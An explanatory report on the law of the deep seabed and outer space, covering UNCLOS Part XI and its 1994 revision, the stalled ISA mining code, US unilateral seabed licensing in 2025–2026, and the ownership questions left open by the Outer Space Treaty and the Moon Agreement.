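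### How coastal states shrank the common pool

While diplomats were discussing how to share the deep seabed, coastal states were expanding their own zones. Chile and Peru had claimed waters out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) in 1947, and many other countries made similar claims in the 1970s. The 1982 Convention allowed every coastal state an exclusive economic zone out to this distance, in which it controls the fish and the minerals in the seabed.

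A state whose continental shelf extends naturally beyond 200 miles also controls the minerals on the outer part. The limit is usually 350 miles from the coast, but it can be farther in some places where the water is shallow enough. Most countries submitted their data on the outer shelf after 2000, but the 1982 rules had already removed this seabed from common property.

Pardo had told the UN General Assembly that the continental shelf, in the geological sense, made up less than 10% of the ocean floor. If national control had stopped at its edge, more than 90% would have become common heritage. The actual division is roughly as follows:

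| Part of the ocean floor | Approximate share |
| --- | --- |
| Within 200 miles of a coast | 36% |
| Continental shelf claimed beyond 200 miles | 10% |
| The Area | 54% |

The area of seabed held in common was therefore about 40% smaller than Pardo might have hoped. The difference is about 130 million square kilometres, not much less than all the dry land on Earth.

Pardo had warned that countries could use tiny islands such as Clipperton to claim huge areas of seabed. A circle with a radius of 200 nautical miles contains about 430,000 square kilometres, more than the area of Germany. France, which won Clipperton in arbitration after doing very little there, now claims a zone of that size around it. Critics point to a rule in the Convention that rocks unable to support human habitation do not have such a zone.

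Coastal states also got the more immediately useful part of the seabed, since most offshore oil and gas lies close to land. Countries with no coast got nothing from the enlargement except a promise of small payments. A state that produces minerals or oil on its shelf beyond 200 miles must pay the Authority a share of their value, to be passed on to other countries. The rate is zero for the first five years and 1% in the sixth, then rises by one percentage point a year to 7%. Developing countries that import the mineral they produce there do not have to pay.

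Many developing countries supported both common heritage and 200-mile zones, although the zones reduced what there was to share. This was reasonable from their point of view, because a coastal state could license drilling in its own zone immediately, while its share of the Area depended on an industry that might never make money and an organisation that did not yet exist.

Pardo's warning about division turned out to be too pessimistic. Except in some disputed areas such as the South China Sea, countries with advanced technology have generally asked permission before drilling in the zones of countries that lack the technology. One likely reason is that the powerful states had large zones of their own that they wanted others to respect. They did not have the same interest in respecting the Area.

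### Why the United States refused to sign

In June 1980, with negotiations still under way, President Jimmy Carter signed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. American companies had spent money on exploration and wanted legal protection before they spent more. The Act lets the government license them to explore and mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, but it did not allow commercial mining before 1988. It disclaims sovereignty over any part of that seabed. Its argument is that mining is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, so a miner can own the nodules it collects without anyone owning the seabed they came from.

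Carter's government presented the Act as a temporary measure until a treaty took effect. Congress created a fund to share some of the revenue with other countries under a future treaty. Developing countries objected that the declaration of 1970 had ruled out this kind of mining. They could point to its statement that the law of the high seas had no substantive rules for exploiting the deep seabed.

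West Germany passed a similar law in 1980, Britain and France in 1981, and the Soviet Union and Japan in 1982. Several of the Western countries and Japan also agreed not to license overlapping sites. In 1984 the United States issued four exploration licences.

By then Ronald Reagan was president and had rejected the Convention. When the conference voted on it in April 1982, 130 countries were in favour, 4 were against and 17 abstained. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against. Britain and West Germany abstained and later refused to sign. France and Japan signed but did not ratify at the time.

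Reagan accepted most of the Convention, and in 1983 he proclaimed an American 200-mile zone that matched its terms. But he objected to Part XI because American companies might have to sell technology to the Enterprise, their future competitor, and American taxpayers would help to finance the Enterprise. He also objected that the nickel ceiling could stop a profitable mine from opening, and that the reference to peoples without independence might allow money to go to national liberation movements.

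He was also worried about losing votes. Many important decisions in the Council required a three-quarters majority, so if all 36 members voted, blocking one took ten votes. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference would review the whole system. If it had not reached agreement after five more years, three-quarters of the parties could adopt and ratify changes that would bind everyone. The United States could therefore join and later be bound by new terms without the Senate's consent.

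This last objection seems the strongest. A government has good reason to hesitate before investing in a mine if other countries can change the rules once the mine becomes profitable, even though the Convention protected existing contracts. The objections to financing and technology transfer are harder to defend on principle, because in 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered American help with both in return for private companies' access to the seabed.

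The national licences were not a very good alternative either. An American licence could keep other American companies off a site, and agreements between governments extended this to companies from a few other countries, but anyone else could still mine there. Banks would probably have hesitated to lend a billion dollars to a mine whose ownership most countries disputed, so even the countries that had rejected Part XI had some reason to want a universal system.

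### What changed in 1994

By 1990 both sides had more to gain from settling the disagreement than from continuing it. Metal prices had fallen during the 1980s, and seabed mining looked decades away. The end of the Cold War had also made central economic planning less popular. The UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal talks that year. In November 1993 the Convention received its sixtieth ratification, which meant it would take effect a year later. Nearly all sixty countries were developing ones, and they would have had to pay for the Authority and the Enterprise without help from most of the world's large economies.

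The General Assembly adopted the new terms on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Their official title describes them as an agreement on the "implementation" of Part XI, but where the two texts conflict, the Agreement prevails. A document of the U.S. Senate more accurately calls its contents "legally binding changes". The main ones were:

| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
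| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if it is unavailable on the open market | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or forms joint ventures; the Authority can ask miners to cooperate |
| Production | Ceiling on nickel for up to 25 years | No ceiling; ordinary trade rules and limits on subsidies |
| Council votes | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds, unless a majority in any chamber objects |
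| The Enterprise | States finance its first mine | States owe it nothing, and it must start with joint ventures |
| Review | Three-quarters of the parties can eventually change the system for everyone | No compulsory review conference; the Council must approve amendments by consensus |

The chambers are groups of Council members with similar interests. Large consumers of the minerals have four seats, countries that have invested most in seabed mining have four, and major exporters from land have four. Developing countries elected to the other seats form a single chamber. Three of the four investor countries can therefore block a decision, which previously took ten votes. The Agreement also guarantees one of the consumer seats to the country that had the largest economy in November 1994, so the United States would have a seat if it joined.

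Mining applications became easier to approve. If the Authority's technical commission recommends approving one, the Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its chambers. If the Council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the application passes.

The reserved-area rule survived, but the company that found a site now has first refusal on a joint venture with the Enterprise there. If the Enterprise does not apply to use the site within 15 years, the company can apply for it, as long as it offers the Enterprise a partnership. The 15 years start when the Authority reserves the site or when the Enterprise becomes independent of the Authority's secretariat, whichever is later. The company may therefore get a share of the reserved site as well as its own.

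The negotiators also agreed that any state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still consider a pending application. The clause protects miners against indefinite delay, and it attracted little attention until Nauru used it in 2021.

### Rescue or surrender?

The main reason to call the Agreement a rescue is who joined. Germany acceded within months, and Japan, France, Britain and Russia had all ratified by 1997. The International Seabed Authority now counts 169 states and the European Union as parties. Without the Agreement, the Convention would still have taken effect in 1994, but the Authority would have had to compete with a group of rich countries issuing their own licences. The basic principles also survived, and no future amendment can abolish common heritage.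 Nobody can own the Area, miners need the Authority's permission, and the Authority must share the benefits.

Critics reply that these principles were the easiest part to concede. In 1982, developing countries had obtained a publicly financed mining company, access to technology and protection for their own mines. The Agreement removed or weakened all three. Countries that lose income from land-based mining now receive compensation from a fund limited to voluntary contributions and whatever is left of the miners' payments after the Authority has covered its running costs. The rules for sharing profits need consensus in the Council, so a single member can block them. This requirement was already in the 1982 text, but it matters more now that profit sharing is the main form of redistribution left.

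The critics may overstate what developing countries lost in practice. The Enterprise's first mine depended on money from governments that refused to join, and the duty to sell technology would not have bound companies from countries outside the Convention. Developing countries gave up promises they probably could not have enforced, and in return they got a smaller claim on mining revenue that most industrial countries accepted. The more serious loss was voting power, because the investor countries can now block rules that would make the claim worth more.

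These concessions were aimed mainly at the United States, which did not join. It signed the Agreement on 29 July 1994, the day after the General Assembly adopted it, and President Bill Clinton sent it and the Convention to the Senate that October. The Senate has never voted on them, and the 1980 Act, which was supposed to be temporary, is still in force.

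## Is the deep-seabed regime holding now that companies want to mine?

The regime is holding in the sense that nobody has mined the Area commercially. But the International Seabed Authority still has no rules for mining, more than three years after its deadline. The United States, which never joined the Authority, is considering applications to mine parts of the Area. The company that has got furthest with the American government also has contracts with the Authority, through two subsidiaries.

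### Nauru's deadline

The Authority adopted its first exploration rules in 2000 and has since approved 32 exploration contracts. In 2014 it began work on rules for extracting and selling the minerals, the part still missing from what delegates call the mining code. To prevent such delays, the 1994 Agreement lets a member state set the Council a two-year deadline for finishing the rules. If the Council misses the deadline, it must "consider and provisionally approve" any pending application, based on the Convention, the Agreement and any provisional rules.

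Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, used the clause in June 2021. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The two years ran out on 9 July 2023 without a code. NORI had not applied for a mining contract, so the Council had nothing to approve. Later that month the Council declared that commercial mining should not begin without rules. It aimed to adopt them in 2025 but missed that date too.

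Governments still disagree about what the Council must do with an application after the deadline. Read literally, the clause seems to leave it little choice but to approve. Opponents of mining reply that "considering" an application would be pointless if the Council could not refuse it, and that the Convention requires effective protection of the marine environment. Nobody has tested the clause, and according to Alberts and Alegría's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, no company has yet applied to the Authority for permission to mine.

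The clause set a deadline for agreeing on the rules but did not make agreement easier. The Council has to adopt them by consensus, so any member can hold them up.

### What the mining code still lacks

In July 2026 the Council worked through the third version of a combined draft. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026), a detailed record of the meetings, describes progress on pilot mining and several questions that remain open:

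- **Liability.** Members disagree about whether a miner should pay for all the damage it causes or only for damage that breaks the rules.
- **Environmental costs.** Some members want to charge miners for harm to ecosystems. Others think it is too early, because scientists know so little about life on the deep seabed.
- **Standards.** The limits on noise, light and clouds of sediment are unfinished. Some members also object to a draft requirement for at least 15 years of monitoring data.
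- **Control of contractors.** A state can sponsor a company under its "effective control", but members are still defining the term. NORI, for example, has a Pacific sponsor and a Canadian parent.
- **Sharing the proceeds.** The Authority could pay member states directly or create a fund to which they would apply.

The Authority may have little mining revenue to share. Oceans North, a conservation group, told the Council about a study which estimated that mines on land could lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed production, far more than the Authority would earn that year. The Authority is supposed to help developing countries that suffer such losses, which could use up its whole income. The estimate is uncertain because the industry does not exist, and countries that import metals would gain from lower prices. But under the principle of common heritage, seabed mining is supposed to benefit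 everyone, and the members have not worked out where that benefit would come from.

By the end of the July session, 46 countries, slightly more than a quarter of the Authority's members, wanted a moratorium or a "precautionary pause" on seabed mining. China, India, Japan and Russia wanted to concentrate on finishing the code, and China argued that agreeing on rules would be the best answer to countries acting alone. The Council asked its staff to draft a roadmap by 31 October 2026 for members to discuss in 2027, but it set no new date for adopting the code.

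The deadlock is not much of a problem for countries that want a pause, because it prevents mining under the Authority just as a moratorium would. But it does not stop companies from mining outside the Authority, and it gives them an argument for doing so. The head of the Authority's technical commission reported that many contractors had spent much less on exploration than they had planned, which the contractors blamed on the lack of mining rules.

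### The American alternative

On 24 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order to speed up American permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues these permits under the 1980 Act, which Congress meant as a stopgap until there was a treaty. Shortly afterwards, The Metals Company's new American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied for two exploration licences and one permit for "commercial recovery" (mining).

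On 21 January 2026, NOAA changed its rules so that a company with enough exploration data can apply for a licence and a mining permit together. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that TMC USA filed the first combined application the next day. The company also increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres.

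TMC USA therefore has two separate applications, both for parts of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a region between Hawaii and Mexico that is rich in nodules:

| | Exploration application ("USA-B") | Combined application ("USA-A") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it asks for | Licence to explore | Licence to explore and permit to mine |
| Area | About 122,000 km² | About 65,000 km² |
| Company's estimate of the nodules | 1.02 billion tons | 619 million tons |
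| Status in late November 2026 | Certified in May; challenged in court on 30 September | Awaiting a decision on certification |

Certification means that NOAA considers the company's plans adequate and believes the company has the money and expertise to carry them out. NOAA must still draft an environmental impact statement, take public comments on it and publish a final version before deciding whether to issue a permit.

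News reports have sometimes confused these stages. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) announces a licence in its headline but describes the certification of the USA-B application. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) suggests that NOAA would decide on the mining permit itself by mid-December. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the American changes more simply, as a streamlining of the licensing process.

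PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) reports that the company's 12 November filing concerns certification of the combined application. NOAA had expected to decide by the end of October and now expects to do so by mid-December. It had not announced a decision by late November. The Metals Company's *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance* (2026) predicted a permit by the end of March 2027, so a mid-December decision would leave about three and a half months for the whole environmental review.

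The lawsuit concerns the exploration application, which the plaintiffs say NOAA certified without letting the public see the relevant documents, including studies of the environmental effects (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). If they win, NOAA may have to repeat the certification, but a ruling on public access would not decide whether the United States can license mining in the Area.

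### Two sets of claims to the same seabed

American claims in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover nearly 80% as much area as the Authority's contracts there. UA.News' *US claims to Pacific Ocean seabed areas could reach 963,000 sq km* gives the totals from Alberts and Alegría's analysis for the environmental news site Mongabay. Seven applications from six companies cover 727,738 square kilometres. Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer, holds two exploration licences from 1984 that cover another 234,896, for a total of 962,634. The Authority's 17 contracts in the zone cover 1.23 million. The American claims are about half as large as the Authority's contract and reserved areas combined.

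Only Lockheed Martin's share, about a quarter of the American total, is licensed. The rest could shrink if NOAA rejects or trims the applications. Still, companies filed most of these applications within eighteen months, while the Authority took 25 years to issue its contracts.

Some of the American applications overlap, and some cover seabed for which the Authority has already issued contracts. They also cover about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's mining company, which does not yet have a mine. The Enterprise's interim head, Eden Charles, told the Council that Arvid Pardo, whose 1967 speech launched the idea of common heritage, would be turning in his grave if these areas were compromised.

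The Metals Company's subsidiary TMC USA has applied for seabed that partly overlaps the contract areas of two sister companies, NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML). This could suit the group very well, since the Authority's contracts keep other members' companies off the sites while an American permit would let TMC USA mine them.

Greenpeace told the Council that the American application used data the sister companies had collected under their contracts with the Authority. The Metals Company says the application draws on more than a decade of environmental studies by the company and its partners. TMC USA is at most about two years old, so much of that work must have come from elsewhere in the group.

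### Is mining a freedom of the high seas?

NOAA's communications director, Kim Doster, told Alberts and Alegría that the United States considers seabed mining one of the "freedoms of the high seas". On this view, mining is open to everyone, like fishing, subject to "reasonable regard" for other states' interests, and Americans need permission only from their own government.

When TMC USA announced in March 2025 that it would apply to mine under American law, the Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral mining "would constitute a violation of international law". At the July 2026 session, members unanimously reaffirmed that only the Authority can regulate mining in the Area. The European Commission also disputes the American position.

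The Convention binds only its members, so it does not settle the argument. To show that the United States is breaking the law, the members need a rule of customary international law, which binds states without a treaty when enough of them follow a practice and accept it as law. Braw (2026), in *Mining without rules*, is therefore more cautious than Carvalho. She writes that the executive order is contrary to the Convention and "might mean" that the United States has violated customary law.

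Even if customary international law banned appropriation of the seabed, states could still dispute whether the ban covered mining. The United States already disclaims sovereignty over the seabed and treats nodules like fish caught on the high seas, which belong to whoever collects them.

One weakness of the comparison with fishing is that fish can breed and replace a catch, while nodules take millions of years to form, so a company that clears a site leaves nothing for the next one. Grotius's point that one ship's passage leaves the sea just as usable for the next does not apply to mining. The American argument also had more support in the early 1980s, when several other industrial countries had similar laws, but those countries have since joined the Authority. The United States can answer that it never accepted the Authority's powers, and a state that objects to a customary rule from the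 start may not be bound by it.

Carvalho's office suggested asking the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion. One draft question was whether non-appropriation had become customary law. Two others were about what members must do to avoid recognising rights over the Area or over minerals taken from it. Most members who spoke liked the idea in principle, but several wanted better questions and more time. Malta, which first proposed common ownership of the seabed, is coordinating work on new drafts for 2027.

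The questions about members' own duties may matter more in practice than the one about customary law. Members can't easily stop an American ship from mining, but they could refuse to process or buy what it brings back. The Metals Company is considering existing processing plants overseas as well as new ones in the United States. Braw also questions whether foreign insurers and companies would take part in mining under an American licence, and a NOAA permit would be worth much less if they refused.

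### Two contractors take the Authority to court

The Authority has more power over its own contractors than over the United States. In January 2026 Carvalho wrote to 21 of them to ask about possible breaches of their contractual duties, including the duty to respect the Authority's control of the Area. A&O Shearman traces the inquiry largely to The Metals Company's plans to mine under American law. All 21 reported no breach, and two also said the request was unlawful.

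The Authority's technical commission flagged NORI and TOML for "possible non-compliance". At the end of May, the two companies took the Authority to the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. According to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*, NORI complained mainly about the effect on its application for a contract extension, and TOML about the wider harm to its interests. Both said the Authority had given them no warning and had not disclosed its reasons. They wanted the tribunal to block any decision against their extensions until the Authority corrected its procedure.

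The Authority argued that the judges had no power to review its discretionary decisions. On 18 July the judges unanimously rejected this argument on questions of fair procedure. They ordered the Authority to explain its questions and procedures and to give both contractors reasonable time to respond, but they refused to suspend the inquiries.

The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) presents the orders as confirming the contractors' rights. *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the judges found these rights only "plausible", which is enough for temporary protection. The judges have not decided whether the Authority treated the contractors unfairly or whether the contractors broke their contracts.

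Two days after the orders, the Council approved NORI's extension. Several governments stressed that the approval did not clear NORI in the inquiry. Greenpeace had warned that imposing no consequences would encourage other companies to bypass the Authority. The Council's caution is understandable, because punishing a contractor before completing a fair inquiry would have given NORI a better case. But the Council gave the technical commission until July 2027 to supply the information that the contractors had requested. If The Metals Company's timetable is right, its American subsidiary could have a mining permit several months before then.

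### How much has failed?

The regime has failed to produce mining rules on time, and the United States, the most important country outside it, does not respect its control of the Area. Its members have been more loyal, and Alberts and Alegría know of no other country that accepts applications to mine international waters on its own authority. The United States still attends the Authority's meetings as an observer, and it told the Council in July that it still supports developing the Authority's rules. When members elected part of the next Council, Italy agreed to give up its seat if the United States joins.

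The seabed is also still less tempting than the number of applications might suggest. A stock promotion that PJ Media discusses put the opportunity at $16 trillion, but this figure comes from a 2019 estimate of all the metal in a vast region and is little guide to the cost of recovering it. The Metals Company is still working on its commercial collection system.

A sale in American waters also indicates how much companies will pay. In November 2026, the US government auctioned exploration leases off American Samoa, where it does not need the Authority's permission. Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026) reports that only two companies attended and that one bid $6 million for more than 31 million acres. Companies might pay more for better-known sites in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, but nobody has shown that mining there is profitable.

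A permit for TMC USA would put more pressure on the regime, especially if the company then mined at a profit. Other governments would have to choose between barring their companies from such mining and letting them join in. The members have repeatedly affirmed the Authority's exclusive control, but they have not agreed on what to do if a ship arrives with nodules mined without the Authority's permission.

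## What did the space treaties forbid, and what did they leave undecided?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to acquire sovereignty over the Moon or any other place beyond the Earth, and no country has openly claimed a moon or planet since. But the treaty does not mention mining, so governments still disagree about whether a company can own ice it digs out of the Moon. The Moon Agreement of 1979 postponed the question until mining was "about to become feasible". Few countries joined it, and the United States and several others have since written their own rules.

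### Why two rivals agreed in 1967

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had both landed unmanned probes on the Moon and were racing to send people, and neither knew who would win. Under the default rules for land that no state owns, the winner might have been able to claim the Moon with very little activity there, as France did with Clipperton Island.

A ban on owning the Moon could suit both sides, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each government values owning the Moon at only 10 points, because it has no immediate use for it, and counts its rival's ownership as a loss of 30, because the rival might put missiles there. With even chances of winning, a race for ownership is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 points to each, while a ban is worth 0. A government would prefer the race only if it thought its chance of winning was above 75%. By early 1969 the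 Americans might have been that confident, which would have made an agreement harder to reach.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a recent model for the Outer Space Treaty in the Antarctic Treaty, which both had signed in 1959. Their main concern was weapons. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously called on states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and in December it unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for space. According to the UN's space office, UNOOSA, the Outer Space Treaty largely followed this declaration. Both countries also had spy satellites passing over each other's territory, and a rule that everyone may use space helped to protect those satellites. They signed the treaty on 27 January 1967, and it took effect that October.

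Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, and its crew planted an American flag. Later that year Congress passed a law declaring that such a flag was not a claim of sovereignty.

### What the treaty covers

The text, in the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, has only seventeen articles, and five of them matter most for ownership:

- Article I lets all states explore and use outer space, with free access to every area of the Moon and other celestial bodies. Exploration and use must benefit all countries and are "the province of all mankind", but the article sets no shares and creates no body to distribute them.
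- Article II bans "national appropriation" of any of these places. A state cannot acquire one by declaring sovereignty over it, "by means of use or occupation", or in some other way.
- Article VI makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space. It must authorise their activities and keep supervising them.
- Article VIII lets a state keep jurisdiction over its spacecraft and their crews. Owners keep their equipment, including anything they build on the Moon.
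- Article IX requires states to act with "due regard" to one another's interests. A state that expects its plans to interfere harmfully with another's work must consult first, but it does not need the other's consent.

Under the Outer Space Treaty, a government that builds a station on the rim of a lunar crater owns the station and can apply its own laws inside, but it does not own the ground underneath. If a company runs the station, the government is still responsible for it. Other parties to the treaty may visit if they give reasonable notice and allow visits to their own stations in return. In Antarctica, by contrast, inspectors can visit at any time.

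The Outer Space Treaty's ban on appropriation has no expiry date and no outer limit, so it applies to other stars as well as to the Moon. But any party can withdraw from the treaty with one year's notice, without giving a reason or getting permission. By comparison, leaving the Antarctic Treaty would take about four years.

A government that gave notice of withdrawal in March 2040 could therefore claim the ground around its station in March 2041. The remaining parties would not have to recognise the claim, and many lawyers think that Article II has become customary law, which would still bind the country after it left. No major power has decided to leave, but if one did, its rivals would have a year's warning and could give notice too, so the whole ban could end quickly.

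Changing the treaty is harder, because an amendment takes effect only once a majority of the parties accept it, and then only for those that do. Any amendment written with advanced AI in mind would meet the same obstacle, since a country that disliked the new rule could keep the old one.

### Can a company own ice from the Moon?

Some craters near the Moon's poles are so deep that sunlight never reaches the bottom, and water has stayed frozen there. A crew could drink it or split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Suppose one of these craters holds 100,000 tonnes of recoverable ice, and a company starts mining 1,000 tonnes a year and selling it to passing spacecraft.

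The argument that the company cannot own the ice has four premises:

1. Nobody may appropriate the Moon by any means, including by using it.
2. The ice is part of the Moon.
3. Digging up the ice and selling it amounts to appropriating it.
4. When a company does this, it counts as "national" appropriation.

All parties accept that Article II bans appropriation, but they disagree about what "by means of use" adds. Article I guarantees the freedom to use the Moon, so Article II cannot treat every use as appropriation. The phrase may only mean that a country cannot gain ownership of a place through long use, as it could on Earth. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, calls the language "unambiguous" and thinks it conflicts with laws that let companies extract resources, but that seems too confident.

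The ice is clearly part of the Moon while it lies in the crater. Defenders of mining say it stops being part of the Moon once it is in a tank, just as a fish stops being part of the high seas once it is in a net. They can also point out that other governments did not treat taking or selling lunar samples as a breach of the treaty. American astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, Soviet probes brought back about 300 grams, and Sotheby's auctioned a few of the Soviet grains for $442,500 in 1993.

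Opponents can answer that the samples were mostly for science, which Article I protects separately, and that a few hundred kilograms is far less than a mine would remove. Scale matters because the ice is not replaced on any useful timescale. After a century, the company in the example would have taken all 100,000 tonnes without ever claiming the crater. If that is lawful, the ban on owning the crater does not stop a company from taking all of its ice.

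But a ban on taking anything would be absurd too, because an astronaut who melted and drank some ice would be breaking the law. The critics need a limit somewhere between a glass of water and a whole crater, and the treaty does not set one.

Some critics of the American position therefore accept extraction but object on other grounds. O'Brien's *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?* starts from the economist Elinor Ostrom's idea of a common-pool resource, one that anybody can use but that shrinks as people use it. O'Brien thinks the treaty lets people acquire lunar ice but forbids them to keep others away from it.

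Article II of the Outer Space Treaty mentions only "national" appropriation, and a few people have concluded that private parties may claim whatever they like. In 2000 an American, Gregory Nemitz, registered a claim to the asteroid Eros. When a NASA probe landed there in 2001, he sent the agency a $20 parking bill. NASA refused to pay, and an American court dismissed his lawsuit in 2004.

Most lawyers reject the loophole because Article VI makes governments responsible for private activities, and because a property right has little effect unless a state enforces it. A government cannot give a company ownership of a crater, since it cannot own one itself. This reasoning settles little about taking ice, because if a government may take ice, it can presumably let its companies do so too.

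The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether removing something from the Moon counts as appropriating it. The freedom to use the Moon and the acceptance of sample-taking make modest mining easier to defend than to condemn, but neither establishes how much anyone may take or whether other countries should get a share. Later practice can help settle what a treaty means only if it shows that the parties agree, and they do not. NSS (2025), a report by the National Space Society, an American group that supports space settlement, records that members of the UN's space committee were still split over whether national mining laws are compatible with Article II.

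### A claim to the orbit above the equator

The first serious challenge to the treaty concerned the geostationary orbit, a ring about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there takes a day to circle the Earth, so it stays above the same spot. This makes the orbit very useful for television and telephone signals, but only a limited number of satellites can share it without interfering with one another.

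In December 1976 Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and several other equatorial countries issued the Bogotá Declaration, in which each claimed sovereignty over the part of the geostationary orbit above its own territory. Anyone who wanted to keep a satellite there would need that country's permission. The parts above the oceans would be common heritage, the status the General Assembly had already given to the deep seabed.

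These countries argued that Article II did not apply to the orbit, which they called a natural resource of the Earth because it exists only through the Earth's gravity. They added that the treaty does not define where outer space begins.

The argument from gravity would apply equally to the Moon, which Earth's gravity also holds in orbit. The lack of a definition of outer space was a better argument, and governments have still not supplied one. The transcript in the United Nations' *Outer Space* lists the "definition and delimitation of outer space" among the subjects for the legal subcommittee of the UN's space committee in April 2026.

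Other governments rejected the claims and went on launching satellites without permission. But the equatorial countries had a reasonable complaint, because rich countries were taking the best positions first. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates satellite positions and radio frequencies, mostly handles requests in the order they arrive. In the 1980s it reserved at least one position for each member country for some services, which gave the equatorial countries and other latecomers a small guaranteed share but no sovereignty.

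### Common heritage on the Moon

Between 1972 and 1979 the UN's legal subcommittee on space drafted a more detailed treaty, the *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979). It applies only within the solar system, to every celestial body except the Earth.

Article 11 of the Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". It repeats the ban on national appropriation and closes the supposed loophole for individuals by barring any state, organisation, company or person from owning the surface, the subsurface or resources "in place". Putting a station on the Moon does not create ownership of the land either. The words "in place" seem to allow ownership of ice once it is extracted.

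The parties also promise to set up an international regime to govern mining. It would have four main purposes: orderly and safe development, rational management, more opportunities to use the resources, and an "equitable sharing" of the benefits. The sharing would give special consideration to both the needs of developing countries and the efforts of countries that contributed to exploration. Under that wording, a government that paid for the exploration and one that could not afford any could each expect the larger share.

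The Agreement created neither a public mining company nor an organisation like the seabed's Authority. Under Article 11, common heritage "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement", so the seabed's rules would not automatically apply. O'Brien takes this to mean that "common heritage" has no legal force beyond the rules that the parties later adopt. A country that ratified in 1979 could not know whether a future regime would be quite friendly to companies or resemble the seabed rules that American companies were then fighting.

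### When is mining "about to become feasible"?

The parties must set up the mining regime "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". This is a trigger, but the Agreement does not specify what has to be feasible or who judges whether it is. Several events could qualify:

- In 1969 astronauts dug up lunar soil and took it home, which showed that extraction was technically possible.
- In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, at prices from $1 to $15,000. The purchases were meant to establish that companies could sell it. By mid-2025 none had delivered any, because several of the missions had failed.
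- In the future, a pilot plant might produce its first tonne of ice.
- Later still, a mine might start making a profit.

These events could be more than a century apart. The parties are long overdue if "feasible" means technically possible, but they may have decades left if it means profitable.

Article 18 comes closest to setting a procedure. Since July 1989, five years after the Agreement took effect, one-third of the parties have been able to ask for a review conference, which the UN secretary-general must call if a majority agree. The conference must consider the mining regime, taking account of new technology. With the present 17 parties, six would have to ask and nine agree. They have never done so. The Agreement also put a review on the General Assembly's provisional agenda after ten years, but the Assembly took no further action when the subject came up in 1994.

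Nine countries could therefore decide that it was time to negotiate. The United States, China and Russia would not be among them, would not have to attend and would not be bound by the result. Even for the parties, the Agreement sets no deadline for the negotiation and does not specify what happens if it fails.

Under Article 6, parties may collect samples and use lunar materials during scientific work "in quantities appropriate for the support of their missions". A research crew could melt ice to drink, and probably also make fuel for the flight home. This permission would not cover selling 1,000 tonnes a year to other people's spacecraft, because that is not scientific investigation.

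The Agreement does not expressly ban such sales. American negotiators maintained in 1979 that it imposed no moratorium, and Article 11 partly supports them. It requires all activities involving natural resources to be compatible with the purposes of the future regime, which suggests that some could begin before the regime exists. On that reading, the company could sell its ice if it managed the crater sensibly and shared some of the benefits. Opponents can reply that nobody can share benefits equitably before the parties agree on what is equitable, so an investor would still face legal uncertainty.

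It is also hard to choose when to negotiate. If governments negotiate long before mining is possible, they have to guess at costs and prices, as they did with nickel from the seabed. If they wait until it is nearly possible, they know which countries will profit, and a country with a working ice mine has much less reason to accept equitable sharing than one that only hopes to build one. Waiting may also delay mining itself, since companies may not invest without rules, and governments may not write rules until companies have invested. The review date for Antarctica's mining ban is more workable in this respect because it is a fixed year, 2048, and doesn't depend on judging whether mining is nearly possible.

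### The campaign against the Moon Agreement

American diplomats had accepted the text at the UN, but opposition grew quickly at home. The L5 Society, a group of enthusiasts who wanted to build settlements in space, led the campaign. According to O'Brien, it objected that the Agreement made no provision for private settlements with their own government. The Society, which later became part of the National Space Society, hired Leigh Ratiner, a lobbyist who knew the seabed negotiations well. Two senior senators, Frank Church and Jacob Javits, urged the State Department to oppose the Agreement. The Senate held hearings in 1980, and the United States never signed.

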